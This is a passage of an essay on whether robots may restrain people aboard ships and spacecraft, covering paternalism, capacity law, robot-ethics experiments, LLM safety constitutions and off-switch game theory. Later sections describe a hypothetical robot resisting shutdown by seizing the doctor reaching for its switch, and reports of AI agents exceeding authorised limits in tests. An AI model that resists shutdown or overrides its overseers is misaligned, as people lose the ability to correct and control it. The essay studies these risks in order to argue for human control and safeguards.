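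The mistaken astronaut is like the man on the bridge. She wants to board a capsule, not to die, so holding her helps her do what she wants, and the robot can let go as soon as she hears that the capsule has gone. The psychotic astronaut falls under the exception for delirium. Under Mill's rule, the robot may tell the rescuer about the glove but may not hold her back, because the harm she faces is not certain and only she can judge whether her crewmate's life is worth the risk.

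Mill argued that we may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, because he does not want to fall. That reason does not apply to an astronaut who wants to die. A robot may restrain such an astronaut only if there is evidence that their state of mind prevents them from reflecting properly.

Later philosophers distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism, which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended in *Harm to Self* (1986), allows interference only when a dangerous choice is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows overriding an informed and voluntary choice. Its defenders can point out that death is irreversible and that people often misjudge risks even when they know the facts. But to justify stopping the rescuer this way, the robot would need to know that her crewmate's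 life was not worth the risk to her own. No sensor can measure that, so a robot should be limited to soft paternalism, even if people decide to allow hard paternalism among themselves.

### Why behaviour does not show capacity

Doctors and courts usually ask a narrower question than whether a choice is voluntary. They ask whether the person has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, the test is in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to

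- understand the relevant information,
- retain it long enough to decide,
- use or weigh it, or
- communicate a choice by any means.

The Act presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to show otherwise. It also doesn't allow anyone to be judged to lack capacity merely because of their appearance, or because of a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A crew can use the same test even where the Act does not apply.

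The 1993 English case *Re C* shows that a psychiatric diagnosis is not enough to establish that a person can't make their own decisions. C was a 68-year-old patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon gave him a 15 per cent chance of survival unless his leg was amputated below the knee. C refused the amputation. He also falsely believed that he had had a brilliant international career in medicine. The judge nonetheless found that C understood and believed the information about his leg and could weigh it, and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent. More limited treatment averted the immediate danger.

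C could have lacked capacity for other decisions. Likewise, a crewmate whose only delusion is about the air outside might be able to refuse an injection but not to judge whether that air is breathable. Capacity can also change within minutes. Oxygen shortage can ruin a pilot's judgement while they feel perfectly well, and their judgement may return once they put on a mask.

If a suicidal astronaut and a rescuer struggle in an airlock, a camera may show only two people reaching for the same valve. A robot could mistake one for the other, because the suicidal astronaut may be calm while the rescuer is shouting and shaking. To learn more, someone would have to ask them what they think is on the other side of the hatch, what they expect to happen, and why they want to go. A robot that can hold a conversation could ask these questions, but people may lie or refuse to answer, and silence is not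 evidence that someone is unable to make their own decisions.

Physical measurements can sometimes help a robot judge whether people are thinking clearly. If the cabin is short of oxygen, the robot has good reason to doubt everyone's judgement, including that of the person giving it orders. Even then, the reading is a stronger reason to offer a mask and call for help than to hold someone, because it doesn't show that a particular person has misunderstood the danger they face.

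A refusal of treatment rarely has to be dealt with in seconds. If a crew member with appendicitis refuses surgery, a doctor normally has time, in person or by radio, to explain the consequences and assess her capacity to decide. If she has that capacity, holding her down for the anaesthetic would be wrong, even if she will probably die without surgery. If she lacks it, whether to treat her is a medical decision, and a robot's strength has no bearing on whether treatment is right.

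### The suicidal astronaut

The best argument for stopping a suicide attempt is that the wish to die often passes. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed up 515 people who were stopped from jumping off San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. The people who were stopped may have been less determined than those who jumped, so the figure does not show how everyone would have fared if stopped. But it does show that stopping an attempt often gives someone years of life rather than a few more days.

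On the soft view, this evidence supports a short hold. A stranger who finds a man on a bridge cannot know whether he has considered his decision for years or for ten minutes, and wrongly letting him jump is permanent. The same uncertainty justifies having the robot hold the suicidal astronaut's arm until a crewmate arrives, but not for a week. By then, somebody can assess his capacity, talk to him and treat him, and he no longer needs a robot to restrain him.

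Some people who want to die have capacity. A crew member with an incurable and painful illness, months from any hospital, might calmly decide to end her life, and some countries would allow a doctor to help her. Hard paternalists would still stop her, while soft paternalists would not. In the few seconds before she acts, a robot cannot tell her apart from someone in a passing crisis. That uncertainty could justify one brief hold, but not a second after her crewmates had established that the decision was hers.

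Fear of being restrained may also keep people from asking for help. Astronauts already have career reasons to hide psychological symptoms. If they also expect a robot to grab them, some may not tell anyone they are thinking about suicide, and the crew would lose its best chance to help. There are no known studies of this effect in crews with restraint robots, but the risk is a reason to give people a way to ask for help without alerting the robot.

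Crew members could agree in advance to let a robot hold them. Psychiatrists use the name "Ulysses contract" for an agreement in which a patient, while well, accepts treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. An astronaut's own advance agreement would be a better reason to hold her during psychosis than a designer's guess about her interests. Her consent may mean little, however, if she would have lost her place on the mission by refusing to sign. The agreement should also cover only the illness and the danger that she had in mind when she signed.

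### Is any self-harm private on a vessel?

A captain might reply that Mill's harm principle was meant for life on land. Everyone aboard a vessel depends on everyone else, so a crew member who harms herself also harms the rest of the crew, and the principle itself would permit force.

Mill anticipated a version of this objection. He accepted that people who damage themselves often hurt those who depend on them, but he thought society should step in only when there was definite damage to others or a definite risk of it. He argued that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or police officer should be punished for being drunk on duty, because they can no longer carry out the specific duty they have.

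The captain's argument is strong when the suicidal astronaut is the only person who can land the spacecraft and the landing is tomorrow, because his death would probably kill the others. But holding his arm only keeps him alive, and the crew also need him to land the spacecraft. A restrained crew member does no work, and someone else has to stop working to watch him. The crew's need for him strengthens the case for restraint only if he is likely to recover in time and be willing to do the job.

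Without a specific duty, the argument that crewmates depend on one another would justify force in almost any case. Astronauts exercise for about two hours a day because weightlessness weakens their bones and muscles, and someone who skips her sessions may be too weak to help a crewmate in an emergency. If that were enough to justify force, a robot could hold her on the treadmill, choose her meals and keep her in bed until she had slept eight hours. Mill attacked a similar argument from campaigners for prohibition, who claimed that other people's drinking violated their "social rights". He wrote of this principle that "there is no violation of liberty which it would not justify".

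So the crew should have to name the task that will fail, say when it will fail, and explain why nobody else can do it. Most cases of self-neglect do not meet that standard, and the commander can usually handle them by talking to the person or changing the rota. Cases involving passengers on a cruise ship or airliner almost never meet it, because the crew does not rely on passengers to run the vessel. The crew's dependence on someone can also be a reason not to restrain them. The stranded crewmate outside depends on the rescuer, and a robot that held her back for the crew's sake could leave him to die.

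### From permission to duty

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots in his story *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, or to let them come to harm "through inaction". The second half of this law requires a robot to intervene, rather than merely allowing it to, and has no exception for someone who has agreed to the risk.

The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders unless this would conflict with the First, so if the rescuer told the robot to let go, it would have to refuse for as long as it expected her to come to harm outside. Taken literally, the First Law also sets no minimum for how serious or how likely the harm must be, so it covers a burnt finger as well as a death. A robot can break the First Law by acting too late, but not by restraining someone without injury, however unwelcome the restraint, so a designer who followed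 the law would have every reason to make the robot grab people too often.

Asimov saw some of these problems. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recount how the robot in *Runaround* gets stuck circling a pool of fuel because an order to fetch it conflicts with a danger to itself. The robot breaks out of the loop only when a man deliberately walks into danger. His plan works because the robot must protect him even from a risk he has knowingly accepted.

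A later story, *Little Lost Robot* (1947), is even closer to the rescuer's case. Scientists at a research base in space sometimes have to expose themselves briefly to radiation. The dose is safe for them, but robots keep rushing in to pull them out, and the radiation destroys the robots. So the base obtains a few robots without the inaction clause. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, objects that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

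Her objection suggests a narrower duty. A robot need not protect everyone from every harm, but once it restrains someone, it is responsible for what the restraint does to them. If the person stops breathing, the robot must not treat this as a harm it merely failed to prevent.

### Robots that kept other robots out of a hole

In 2014, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a small physical test of the inaction clause, which Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. A simple wheeled robot called an e-puck had to reach a target while avoiding a hole in the ground. Other e-pucks played the part of humans heading for the hole.

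Before each move, the robot internally simulated its available actions to predict how each would affect the robot and the "humans". In the basic scheme, a safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If all the robot's actions leave the human equally safe, it carries on with its task. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human, even if that means a collision it would normally avoid. The physical robot used a more complicated version, which also weighed the robot's distance from the target and from the "humans".

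The robot rescued a single "human" every time. When there were two, it rescued both in 9 per cent of runs, only one in about 49 per cent and neither in about 42 per cent. The result depended on sensor noise, which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

The robot drove towards the "humans", whose programming made them turn away from obstacles. It did not hold any of them. The suicidal astronaut would go round an obstacle or push past it, and the psychotic astronaut might not recognise it as a warning. So the experiment supports getting in the way of someone who will change course, but it offers no evidence about gripping someone who keeps going.

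Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the task on a grid of 25 squares and used a model checker, software that examines every possible course of events in a program. They proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. They could not prove this for every human, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Such a proof shows that a robot follows its rule, but the rule may be wrong.

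In this case the rule leaves out what the human wants. A small extension shows how much depends on that. Let $p$ be the probability that the person will fall if the robot does nothing, and let $w$ be a penalty for overriding a choice that the person is competent to make. If the robot weighs the scores by their probability, it should block the person only when

$$10p > 4 + w$$

With no penalty, the robot intervenes whenever the chance of a fall is above 40 per cent, and it treats all four astronauts alike. If $w$ is more than 6, it does not intervene even when the fall is certain. The penalty should be zero for the mistaken and psychotic astronauts and high for the rescuer. But to set it correctly, the robot must know which astronaut it is dealing with, and it cannot learn this from a simulation of their movements.

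Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield tested the same idea with humanoid robots in *An Architecture for Ethical Robots Inspired by the Simulation Theory of Cognition* (2018). They programmed a Nao, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall, to follow a version of Asimov's laws, and used a second Nao to stand in for the human. In four experiments with simple scenarios, the first robot's internal simulation allowed it to keep the second from harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), the same two researchers showed that small changes could make such a robot competitive or aggressive, since a robot that can predict how to keep people from danger can also predict how to keep them from things they want.

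### What written constitutions tell a robot to do

The e-puck's designers had to express ethics as numbers, but robots that run on large language models can receive rules in ordinary English. The model checks instructions against this list of rules, called a constitution, to determine whether they are acceptable.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. They used AI models to add hazards to photographs of homes and offices, and to turn US hospital injury reports into short scenarios. Each question describes a situation and an instruction. The model judges whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. The researchers compared the answers with people's votes. They also ran an "adversary" test, prompting the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still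 obey its constitution.

The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with the human votes under four of the 339 constitutions and baselines.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

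The headline result of 84.3 per cent is therefore an average of two very different tests. In the normal test, the best constitution beat Asimov's laws by less than three points, although it has about 300,000 characters and his laws have 370. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent. Long constitutions mainly help when something has corrupted the model's judgement. The model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question.

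One injury scenario concerns a 68-year-old woman who is about to climb onto a chair to reach a high shelf. A model scores a point if it recognises that standing on the very edge of the chair is a bad idea. Whether a robot may pull her off the chair is a separate question. On Mill's view, her mistake would normally justify only a warning. A model could therefore answer every such question correctly and still grab people who are entitled to take the risk.

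*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion benchmark, tests more dramatic choices. The researchers asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, television series, novels and science books when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model then generated 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from these moments. Three people labelled a test set of 264 answers to 51 questions, drawn from six works. The fictional machines' decisions matched the human labels only 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8 per cent with one.

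The constitution that reached 95.8 per cent was a version of Asimov's Three Laws that a language model had amended once. Its score fell to 45 per cent in the adversary test. The best constitution generated from science fiction averaged 91.9 per cent across both tests. These figures cover only the 189 answers on which all three labellers agreed. The researchers acknowledge that this restriction probably favours easy questions. People disagree most about cases like the suicidal astronaut's, so the figures probably leave such cases out.

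The generated rules conflict when someone refuses protection. Under the science fiction constitution with 128 rules, a robot should not put observation above intervention when someone's safety or wellbeing is at risk (rule 2). It should also seek the crew's consent whenever possible before acting in ways that could affect them badly (rule 14), respect people's explicit choices (rule 18) and protect individual autonomy (rule 21). A shorter constitution with a similar origin forbids controlling others against their will, yet its first rule puts safety above every other objective.

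If the rescuer says "let me go", the second rule favours holding her and rule 18 favours releasing her. The software that assembled the constitutions sorted their rules by importance, so a robot that treated the order as a ranking would put protection first. A robot that gave the rules equal weight could hold her or release her, and small changes in wording might decide which. The researchers acknowledge that rules may conflict and want people to review and edit any constitution before use. They released these for research only. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

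Amending the rules may not solve the problem. Sermanet and colleagues describe how a strict reading of the First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. Their software changed the rule to require the robot to minimise harm overall. That would allow the operation, but it would also allow the robot to amputate C's leg over his objection, because the new rule leaves out who has the right to decide.

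Newer tests are closer to what a robot would see. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and draws on injury reports and a set of physical safety constraints. That could help a robot recognise that the capsule has gone or that a glove is leaking. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots and other embodied AI, calls text-only tests useful but limited, because even one action can immediately change the risks. Resetting a simulation would undo a simulated astronaut's broken wrist, but the survey also points out that a reset does not demonstrate recovery in the physical world.

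### Which harms must a robot prevent?

A designer has to decide what the robot does when it can't tell which astronaut it is facing. A wrongful ten-second grip on a padded forearm is usually far less serious than a preventable death. This favours a brief hold in the airlock, where death would be almost certain, but not when a crew member skips a meal, refuses an injection or climbs onto a chair, because then the danger is smaller or there is time to talk.

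The robot's duty could therefore be limited to warning the person and calling the crew, which it can do for almost any serious danger without touching anybody. It would be allowed, but not required, to hold someone only when death or grave injury was seconds away, a warning had failed or could not come in time, and nothing showed that the person understood the danger and had chosen it. A crewmate would then have to take over. Otherwise, the robot could use the same uncertainty about the person's choice to justify one short hold after another, and someone who should have been held for ten seconds could be restrained for a day.

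There would be plenty of evidence that the rescuer had chosen the risk. She is wearing a suit, has told the crew where she is going, and can explain what might happen to the glove. The robot should warn her but not restrain her. Since it doesn't need to breathe, it could also offer to go in her place.

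## Who commands the robot, and who can make it let go?

If a robot may hold someone only until a crewmate takes over, it matters which crewmate can give it orders, and who can overrule that person when an order is wrong. The law already gives one person aboard the power to order restraint, but lawmakers assumed that other people would carry out the order. Unlike a crew member, a robot cannot refuse on grounds of conscience, and it might treat an attempt to switch it off as a danger to the vessel.

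### Who may order restraint now

Section 105 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, in *Part IV Safety*, gives the master of a British ship broad power to have anyone on board restrained "if and for so long as it appears to him necessary or expedient" for safety, good order or discipline. The master can have others carry out the restraint, but it must end once the master no longer thinks it necessary or expedient.

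An aircraft commander needs firmer grounds to restrain someone. Under the 1963 Tokyo Convention, which *The Extradition (Tokyo Convention) Order 1997* (1997) reproduces, the commander may take reasonable and necessary measures, including restraint, only if they reasonably believe that a person has committed, or is about to commit, an offence or an act that threatens safety or order. Under Article 7, which the East German official gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989) printed in English, the restraint normally ends when the aircraft lands. Exceptions include forced landings and cases where the passenger agrees to fly on under restraint. A later protocol, published by the UN aviation agency ICAO, leaves the power to restrain with the commander.

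The US regulations in eCFR's *Space Flight* include the space station's crew code of conduct. It lets the station commander use "any reasonable and necessary means" to maintain order and keep the crew safe, subject to the authority of the flight director on the ground. The code does not mention restraint. Separate rules for NASA's other missions explicitly allow physical force and restraint. The commander can keep someone restrained until the crew can deliver them to the proper authorities, which could take more than a year on a Mars mission. These rules do not cover commercially licensed flights.

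None of these texts mentions a machine, and all of them depend on a person's judgement, such as what appears necessary to the master or what the aircraft commander reasonably believes. The most natural reading is that a commander may use a robot to carry out a restraint, as a master may order a sailor to tie someone up, but may not let the robot make the decision. No court appears to have ruled on this point. A standing order to "seize anyone who touches the hatch" is a borderline case, and would be hardest to defend under the Tokyo Convention, which requires the commander to have grounds for suspecting a particular person.

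The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code allows software to perform many of a ship's functions, but a human master should always be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore if nobody is aboard, but should be on board if anyone else is. Any ship under the code with somebody to restrain should therefore also have a human aboard who can decide whether to restrain them.

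The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The present code covers cargo ships, not cruise ships or warships, and its provisions on human control were not written for robots that restrain people.

### Operate, approve or stop

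A person could operate the robot's arm directly, approve each restraint before it begins, or let the robot act and keep the power to stop it. No known trial has compared these arrangements on someone who was struggling, so the times in the table are assumptions. They apply when the person in control is aboard and awake.

| Arrangement | Time before the grip closes | Effect of a communication delay | Likely error |
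|---|---|---|---|
| A human operates the robot | 10–30 seconds | Every movement and correction comes late | The grip is clumsy or too late |
| A human approves each use | 5–15 seconds | The grip starts late | The human repeats the robot's mistake or answers too late |
| The robot acts and a human can stop it | 1–2 seconds | A wrongful grip lasts longer | The robot seizes harmless people |

A crew member drifting at 1 metre per second towards a hatch 5 metres away will reach it in five seconds. On these assumptions, only a robot that acts before getting approval is sure to reach them in time. A crewmate who was already watching might just be able to approve the action quickly enough.

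Delay affects direct operation most, because the operator has to respond continuously to what the person does. A link through a high-orbit satellite can add half a second between a movement and the operator's response. In that time, a wrist moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 80 centimetres. At the Moon, a signal's round trip takes about 2.6 seconds, and the wrist could travel more than 4 metres. Near Mars, the round trip takes roughly 6 to 44 minutes, so nobody on Earth could safely operate the robot's arm.

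Approval from Earth would also come too late near Mars, but a check by someone aboard could prevent many mistakes. In the earlier false-alarm example, an independent check cut wrongful restraints from about seven per mission to fewer than one.

Without that check, the harm depends on who can end each hold. If a crewmate ended each one after 20 seconds, the wrongful holds would total about two and a half minutes. If only Mission Control could end them and each lasted 44 minutes, they would total more than five hours. People on board must therefore have the power to stop the robot.

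Requiring someone aboard to approve a restraint seems the best normal rule. A brief emergency hold, like the one in the airlock, can start without approval, but the grip should open unless a person soon confirms it. Direct operation is more useful once the immediate danger has passed, for example when a crewmate needs to move the arm so a doctor can reach the patient.

### When command is disputed

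Suppose low oxygen has confused the commander, who orders the robot to restrain the engineer repairing the air supply. If the robot obeys only the commander, it would seize the one person who could save the crew. Letting the robot declare the commander unfit could prevent this, but it would also give the robot the power to depose anyone in charge.

Under existing rules, people decide who commands. The station's partners settle the order of succession before flight, and on NASA's other missions the agency's Administrator, or someone the Administrator designates, decides whether to relieve a commander. Near Mars, an answer from Earth could take 44 minutes, but the regulation doesn't require the designated person to be on Earth, so NASA could choose someone aboard. The robot should accept a change of command only when the authorised people have made and recorded it. Until then, the crew need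 a way to make the robot let go without first taking command of the ship.

An order to release someone should override an order to keep holding them, no matter who gives it. Rank settles most disagreements between two officers, and IMO's code allows only one responsible master at a time, but the senior officer is not always right. A junior officer beside the person may notice that her lips are turning blue while the captain, on the bridge, orders the robot to keep holding her. If the junior officer is wrong, the crew can usually catch the person again or close a door, but they cannot undo a death. The rule has a serious drawback at an unlocked hatch, where a mistaken release could kill everyone, and this is a reason to secure the hatch by other means.

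A faction could use the robot to seize its opponents. Today, a captain who wants to seize someone has to persuade several other people to help, but with a robot, one person with the command codes might be enough. Designers could limit the damage by letting the robot hold only one person at a time, for no more than a few minutes, and by having it report every hold to the whole crew and to the ground. These limits would slow a small faction but would not stop a majority from holding people by hand.

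Attackers can also forge commands, for example with a stolen password or an imitation of the captain's voice. If they compromise a control centre ashore, IMO's code calls for a separate mechanism to cut it off. The ship then enters a predefined safe state, or control passes to another location. For a restraint robot, the safe state should be an open gripper. An order to grip should require proof of identity, but an order to release should not, so that a forger could free someone but not seize anyone. Even a forged release could be dangerous if the robot were restraining someone attempting murder and an accomplice played a recording of "let go".

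### How switching it off becomes a threat

Suppose designers tell a robot to restrain anyone who endangers the vessel. It is holding the psychotic woman near the hatch when the ship's doctor sees her struggling to breathe and reaches for the off switch. The robot calculates that switching it off would free the woman, who might then open the hatch and kill the crew. Under its rule, the doctor is now endangering the vessel too, so it grabs his wrist with its second arm.

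A robot could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, because it has a goal that it cannot achieve once it is off. Other machines might have to find a way to disable the switch, but a restraint robot is built to hold people and could stop someone from reaching the switch. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their authorised limits during tests. These incidents show that limits can fail, but the agents were software working on computer networks, so the incidents do not show how often a robot would resist being switched off.

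Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when a machine has reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, but it does not know $U$ exactly. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

A human who always chooses correctly will allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. The average value of waiting is therefore at least as high as that of the robot's best choice on its own:

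$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\geq\;\max(E[U],0)$$

The robot gains from waiting whenever $U$ could be either positive or negative, because it learns from the human's decision. A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn, so it has reason to wait only if the human never makes mistakes. Human error can weaken the incentive to wait even for an uncertain robot. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

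*The Off-Switch Game* therefore recommends building robots that are realistically uncertain about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain asks about everything and becomes inefficient. The original model assumes the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

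### When overriding people pays

A simple example shows how human error changes the robot's incentive. Suppose that restraining someone is worth +10 with probability 0.9, because the danger is real, and −20 with probability 0.1, because the person is harmless. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, the average value is

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 20=7$$

Now suppose that it defers to a human who makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, whether the danger is real or not. A justified restraint goes ahead only if the human is right, and a wrongful one only if the human is mistaken:

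$$0.9(1-p)\times 10-0.1p\times 20=9-11p$$

Deferring to a human who is never wrong is worth 9, while acting alone is worth 7. If the human is wrong with probability $p$, deferring is worth $9-11p$, so its advantage disappears at $p=2/11$, or about 18 per cent. A robot built to maximise this value would gain by overriding anyone it estimated to be wrong more often than that.

Greater confidence makes the robot less tolerant. If it puts the probability that a restraint is justified at $q$, and $q$ is high enough for acting alone to be worthwhile, the break-even error rate is

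$$p^*=\frac{2(1-q)}{2-q}$$

At $q=0.99$, this is only about 2 per cent. A tired crewmate woken in the dark could easily make mistakes more often. The robot may also be wrong about its own reliability. If its restraints were justified only 90 per cent of the time, overriding a crewmate with a 5 per cent error rate would reduce the average value from 8.45 to 7.

### Why the robot must not judge who is competent

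The 18 per cent threshold could help keep toddlers and drunk people away from the off switch, but the robot would have to estimate each person's error rate, and its own mistakes would distort the estimate.

Suppose that the crew never make a mistake. Only 70 per cent of the restraints that the robot proposes are justified, but it calculates as if 90 per cent were. The crew correctly reject 30 per cent of its proposals. According to the robot's model, they should reject a share equal to

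$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p$$

Setting this equal to 0.3 gives $p=0.25$. The robot therefore concludes that a perfect crew is wrong a quarter of the time, and more frequent corrections would raise this estimate. Because 0.25 is above its threshold, the robot starts to override the crew, even though acting alone is actually worth 1 and deferring would be worth 7.

Better statistics would not solve the problem in an emergency. A robot that cannot detect smoke will classify the crew member smashing the panel as irrational, along with anyone who tries to free her. It cannot judge competence from movements alone, just as it cannot judge decision-making capacity that way.

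In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what an imperfect human wants from a series of orders. They proved that if the robot's model is accurate, it does better on average by acting on its best estimate of what the human wants than by obeying every order, and that the improvement comes entirely from disobeying some orders.

The result changed when the robot's model of the human's preferences was wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey an initial set of orders while it checks whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if the model can't. They used ten orders in their simulation, but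 a restraint robot might not receive ten genuine restraint orders in its working life, and the first could be fatal.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a machine that each see only part of the situation. Even when the human is perfectly rational, the machine can have reason to disable its off switch because it has information the human lacks. For example, the doctor may sensibly decide to free the woman without knowing that the inner hatch has failed. Giving the doctor more information might not solve the problem, because in some cases the paper analyzes, a machine is less likely to defer to a better-informed human.

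The best argument for letting the robot override people is that it would sometimes be right. In the original example, with a human who errs 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5.7 points and acting alone is worth 7, so always obeying a release order would lose an average of 1.3 points per case. In the example of the perfect crew, though, overriding them lost 6 points. These figures are invented, but the crew can often make up for a robot that lets go too soon by holding the person themselves, whereas they may have no way to correct one that refuses to let go.

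Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. For restraint, obedience should depend on the order. A robot may refuse an order to grip someone's neck, because refusing leaves people in control, but it should not refuse an order to let go.

### Four safeguards and how they fail

The simplest safeguard is to let any other crew member release the restrained person with a spoken command, a gesture or a button. The robot should then open its gripper, move its arm away and not grip again without new approval. The restrained person's own command cannot release them, because the robot could then never restrain anyone who objected. But the robot should respond to that command by calling a crewmate immediately, and it should let go at any sign that the person is having difficulty breathing.

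Suppose five crewmates are watching a dangerous hold, any of them can order a release, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the danger and doing so. If they judge independently, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03 per cent. If only the commander can order a release, the chance of failure is 20 per cent. But letting all five order a release also makes mistaken releases more likely. If the hold is justified and each crewmate has a 5 per cent chance of ordering a release by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent. An attacker's friend might also order a release deliberately. In practice the crewmates' errors would not be independent, since they may all believe the same false report or breathe the same bad air.

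A crew member may also be afraid to order a release. Under the regulations in eCFR, a person who wilfully disobeys a commander's order on a NASA mission may be fined or imprisoned. Before the voyage begins, the agency should therefore authorise everyone aboard to order a release.

Two-person authorisation makes it harder to start a restraint. If two people would each wrongly approve one request in ten, and they judge independently, both will wrongly approve only one in a hundred, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second person copies the first. Two people who conspire can defeat the rule. There may also be no time to find a second person when someone is trying to open a hatch. Release should not require two people, because a crewmate alone with the robot could not then free the person it was holding.

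A time limit protects a restrained person if the crew forget about them. A separate circuit could open the gripper after 60 seconds unless a crew member renewed the hold. Without a limit on the total time, the robot could let go and immediately grip again, or a crew member could keep pressing the renewal button out of habit. The limit might also expire while the woman was still trying to reach the hatch. It wouldn't guarantee her safety while she was held, either, because a restrained person can deteriorate within minutes, as Michael Virgil's death showed.

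The last safeguard is a physical switch that cuts power to the arm and lets the spring open the gripper. The legal scholar Neves da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code calls for a navigation override that is simple, independent of the system it controls and immediately available. A restraint robot needs the same kind of override, because software that has misjudged the danger may also fail to respond to a stop command.

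The switch must be out of the robot's reach. If the arm is fixed in place and can extend 2 metres, a switch 3 metres from its base is far enough away. A robot that can move around the vessel may soon be able to reach any switch. It could also block the corridor to the switch, or a second robot could hold the person trying to press it. Putting a switch in every compartment and connecting each one to all the robots would help, but it would give an attacker more places from which to disable the robots. A faction could also guard the switches.

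All these safeguards except the timer depend on somebody else being free and able to respond. If the other crew members are asleep, unconscious or outside the hull, the restrained person may have nobody to help them. The robot should therefore check that a crewmate is responding and open its gripper if nobody answers. Someone determined to die could exploit this, but the alternative is to leave a person restrained with no one watching.

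### Who is responsible for a wrongful restraint?

When a robot restrains the wrong person, the commander may be the easiest to blame. The station code makes its commander "solely accountable" to the flight director for the crew's activities and the success of the mission. But this accountability within the mission does not determine who must pay compensation or face prosecution. Neves da Luz points out that IMO's code does not determine civil or criminal liability either.

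He describes a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. A captain who is asleep when a robot seizes a passenger for three seconds is in that position. It would be unfair to hold the captain responsible for failing to stop the robot, but perhaps not for having allowed it to act without approval.

People should be held responsible for the decisions they were actually able to make. If someone operated the arm, the operator and whoever gave the order should answer for the hold. If someone approved the hold, that person should answer for what they could reasonably have known, and the manufacturer should answer for a misleading display. If the robot acted first, no human made a decision about that particular passenger, so those who designed the robot to act alone or chose to use it that way should bear the main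 responsibility. Settling who is responsible should not delay compensation, so the company that operates the vessel could pay the injured person first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Investigators need a reliable record to trace these decisions. IMO's code calls for ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. That may be enough for a ship that will soon be in port, but a crew returning from Mars would need to keep the data for years. The record should show who ordered or approved the hold, how much force the robot used, who tried to stop it and how long it took to let go. The robot should send a copy to the ground as soon as it can, because the commander who controls the records aboard may be the person under investigation.

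## Is it worse to be restrained by a machine than by a person?

A person restrained by a robot might object that a machine should never have held her, even if the hold was necessary, gentle and short. People often express this objection as a concern about dignity, which can mean any of three things: that she feels humiliated, that others are treating her as an object, or that something unable to answer for its actions is using force on her. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Staff can treat a heavily sedated patient as an object without the patient feeling anything, and a patient can feel humiliated by a nurse who acted properly and is ready to explain why.

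### The argument about autonomous weapons

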